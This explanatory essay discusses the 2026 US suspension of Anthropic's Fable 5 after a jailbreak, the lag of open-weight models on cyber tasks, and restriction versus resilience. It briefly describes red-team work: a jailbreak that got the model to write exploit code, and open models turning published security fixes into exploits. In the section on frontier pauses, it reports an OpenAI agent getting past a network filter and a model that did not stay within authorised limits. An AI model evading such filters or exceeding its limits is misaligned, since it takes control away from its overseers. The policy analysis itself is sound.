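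The formal order came from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. in a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut everyone out by about 10 p.m. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

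The letter cited national security without giving details. Officials told Anthropic that the reason was the jailbreak. Some reports also described fears that a group linked to China might exploit it, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that those reports rest on anonymous sources.

Amazon's researchers had persuaded Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, took a similar view, telling Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask.

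The government's position was more reasonable than this makes it sound. An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. If so, a hole in Fable's safeguards could lead to much worse than what researchers first found through it. A person familiar with the government's thinking also complained that Anthropic had dismissed the report instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a weapon (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

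Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. According to The Next Web, Anthropic promised in return to find and fix security weaknesses, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models.

The suspension showed that a government can take an American company's model away from everyone in an afternoon, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so makes people safer. The order did not cover other models that could do the same tasks, and there is no public evidence that it prevented an attack. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

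### How long restrictions last

Restricting access to a closed model loses most of its effect once an open-weight model reaches the same level. Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score and checking when a closed model first reached it.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lag the frontier in general capability by four months on average, compared with its earlier estimate of three. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On cyber tasks, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The most recent estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind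 on cyber*, places GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing or widening. According to Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, AISI found it narrowing, whereas CAISI found it widening. AISI and CAISI used different tests and models, so both may be right. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would bring Epoch's estimate of four months close to CAISI's estimate of eight.

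AISI warned that these past lags might not predict how soon open models would match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. The first real test was GLM-5.3, which came out in August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests on a benchmark of Chrome browser flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) adds that Anthropic's researchers could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its ordinary abilities. For this one skill, then, an open model roughly matched the restricted one in less than five months.

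The lag differs from one skill to another, which a single figure would hide. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 finished AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network in 1 of 10 attempts, three months after Mythos Preview had managed 3 of 10. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in a test of 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average.

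Open models are also cheap. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that in a test by the company Vals, a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on simulated company networks, compared with 81% for the model OpenAI reserves for trusted partners. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. The low price also helps defenders, who can afford to test their own systems more often.

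### Would an early release have mattered?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's parameters in April. By then, people had been able to download the similarly capable GLM-5.3 for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. The wave of serious vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" came later that month. On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it.

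A quiet September fits Lambert's view, but it would also be expected if the restriction had worked. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, companies with access to Mythos Preview had spent months repairing their software, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws that defenders repaired between April and August an attacker could have used in April.

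Black October does not settle the matter either, because it was mainly a wave of disclosures, and defenders may have found a disclosed flaw first. Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Someone with a browser exploit still has to get people to visit a website that contains it.

### The case for resilience

In May 2026, a month before the suspension, Narayanan and Kapoor set out their objections to restriction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their view of the economy but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify keeping some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor call a policy extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not happened, burdens people not responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking.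 The order against Fable 5 fits all three parts of that description.

They begin with nuclear nonproliferation, which has required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is much easier to control than AI. They estimate that restrictions on AI gain a few months at most. A government that wanted more time would have to control open-weight models, then ordinary paid access to capable models, and perhaps the publication of research. They ask supporters of restriction how far they would go.

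They also consider restriction brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could suddenly remove the protection, leaving a society that had relied on it with few defences. Restriction also concentrates power. If only a few licensed companies may sell capable models, thousands of other firms depend on them, and a fault in one model affects all its customers at once. The suspension illustrated this dependence when a single letter led to every Fable 5 user losing access to the model in under five hours.

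Narayanan and Kapoor note that defenders gained most from the automatic bug-finding tools that came before language models, even though anyone could download those tools for free. They admit that earlier changes caused some harm, since teenagers once brought down some of the largest websites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI, and they want public money for AI-assisted testing of those systems and rewards for people who report flaws in them.

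Jamie Bernardi and colleagues generalised the idea in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability, given how far it has already spread. A society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. Against an attack that locks a hospital's records, a ban on ransom payments makes the crime less attractive, patching software makes it harder, and offline backups let the hospital keep treating patients. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restricting AI, because restriction becomes harder as more developers can build the same systems.

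The main weakness of resilience is that many institutions have to act. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is not good at this, and that it has underinvested in defences even where both sides of the debate agree on them. They see it as an advantage that resilience places no burden on AI companies, but somebody still has to pay for it, and a town's water company has less money than OpenAI. If 95% of 10,000 small utilities improved their security, attackers could still choose from the other 500, which a restriction on access would also protect for as long as it lasted.

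### Comparing the two durations

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, suggested in 2025 that governments should plan around the interval between the first appearance of a capability at one leading company and its general availability. She calls this an "adaptation buffer". AISI now describes the open-weight lag in the same way, as time for defenders to prepare. A simple formula shows when the interval is long enough:

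exposure = D − R, or zero if R is longer

D is the time defenders need and R is the time the restriction holds, both counted from the day the capability first exists. The table uses invented values for D and five months for R, which is close to what happened with Mythos Preview.

| What defenders must do | Time needed (D) | Exposure if R = 5 months | If R doubles | If D halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
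| Install a patch | 6 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reorganise a company's network | 12 months | 7 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| Replace industrial equipment | 72 months | 67 months | 62 months | 31 months |

A five-month restriction is more than long enough for the patch. Doubling it removes 71% of the exposure for the company network, but only 7% for the industrial equipment. Restriction and resilience therefore complement each other best when defenders need somewhat longer than the restriction currently lasts. When they need years, even a much longer restriction leaves most of the danger in place.

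Defenders install patches at different times. If half of the remaining unpatched computers installed a patch each month, about 3% would still be vulnerable after five months. If halving the number took two years, 87% would be. Hacktron expects some systems that run PHP to stay vulnerable for months or years because their owners depend on old software or need to keep them running.

A recovery plan may be the best protection for equipment that takes six years to replace. Suppose an attack would shut a waterworks for 20 days, but staff who have practised running the pumps by hand could restore the supply in two. The plan would prevent 90% of the lost days, even though the equipment would be just as vulnerable. The formula doesn't count this benefit because it measures only how long people are exposed, not how much they would lose.

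### When restriction keeps out defenders

The formula also assumes that defenders start work on the first day. Suppose attackers will have an equivalent model after five months, and defenders need three months with the new model. With access from the start, defenders finish two months before attackers catch up, but if they have to wait four months for access, they finish two months after. Restricting access can therefore cause the exposure it was meant to prevent if it shuts out the people who have to make the repairs.

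This is the strongest objection to the suspension of Fable 5. For a defender who relied on the model, the suspension added as many as 18 days to D but nothing to R, because the developers of open-weight models kept working. Moussouris made the same point to Axios, saying that defenders cannot keep up with attackers unless AI models help them find vulnerabilities.

Open-weight models have the opposite effect, since they give defenders tools that nobody can withdraw. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week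 and a hospital cannot. The Hugging Face case supports Delangue's claim for organisations with expert staff, but Papadatos's argument is stronger for everyone else.

Even security fixes can help attackers. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in their public code before users receive the update, and an attacker can read the fix to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 on Firefox. For about $1,000 in computing costs, the model could turn published fixes into an attack that read files from a visitor's computer. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), it succeeded against all six releases from 17 September to 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time.

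If users received such a fix ten days after its publication, they would be exposed for eight to nine and a half days. Nobody can restrict GLM-5.3 any more, so the only remedy is to deliver updates sooner after a fix is published. Mozilla repaired a flaw that all the attacks had depended on after the researchers reported it. The researchers also spent roughly $100,000 trying to attack Chrome and failed, so a well-defended program can still resist a model of this kind, at least for now.

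### When defences may never catch up

For biological weapons, nobody knows either duration. AISI warns against using its lag for cyber tasks to draw conclusions about other abilities, so R is uncertain. D may be infinite if Amodei is right to doubt that vaccination and treatment can keep pace with a new pathogen. If defences never catch up, a temporary restriction can only postpone the exposure. That delay is still valuable because people are safer in the meantime and researchers may find a new defence.

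Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker needs more than information, so society can intervene at the later steps. They propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps. These measures also help against attackers who never use AI.

But DNA screening also restricts access, to materials instead of models, and has some of the same weaknesses. One careless supplier can fill an order that all the others refused. If each of 38 suppliers caught a dangerous order 95% of the time and they never shared warnings, a buyer who approached all of them would have an 86% chance of getting past at least one. If the first supplier to refuse alerted the rest, the chance would be far lower. Screening therefore needs common rules and shared alerts, similar to what nonproliferation treaties provide for nuclear materials.

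This makes biology the best case for both restricting access and strengthening defences. Refusals in public models and limits on the most capable biological tools reduce the number of people who attempt an attack, and screening stops some of those who do. Neither would be enough for long against someone with an unrestricted model, a laboratory and a source of unscreened materials.

### Slowing the frontier

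Developers can also delay the capability itself. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After an agent got past a network filter during training on 20 September, OpenAI stopped all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026.

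These pauses mainly addressed a company's control over its own agents. They gave engineers time to add safeguards but did not stop anyone else. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from 12 September, Amodei proposed broader measures: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and seeking cooperation between countries. According to ANI, Anthropic committed to the first measure, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

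Whether a slowdown gives defenders more time depends on how much the developers of open-weight models rely on the leading companies. Suppose closed models would gain a new hacking ability in January and open ones in July. If the leading companies pause for three months, their models gain it in April. If the open developers work independently, their models still gain it in July, and defenders have the better tools to themselves for three months instead of six. If the open developers learn mainly from the leaders, for instance by training on their models' answers, the open models gain the ability in October. Defenders then still have six months, starting three months later.

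The same worry about rivals led Anthropic to weaken a safety pledge. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. A company that paused without such a lead would lose its position and might do nothing to help defenders.

Amodei's second and third steps are meant to solve this problem, but they would have to include the developers whose models end the restrictions. Many of these are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of new models do not cover open-weight ones, so they currently apply only to models that their developers can still withdraw.
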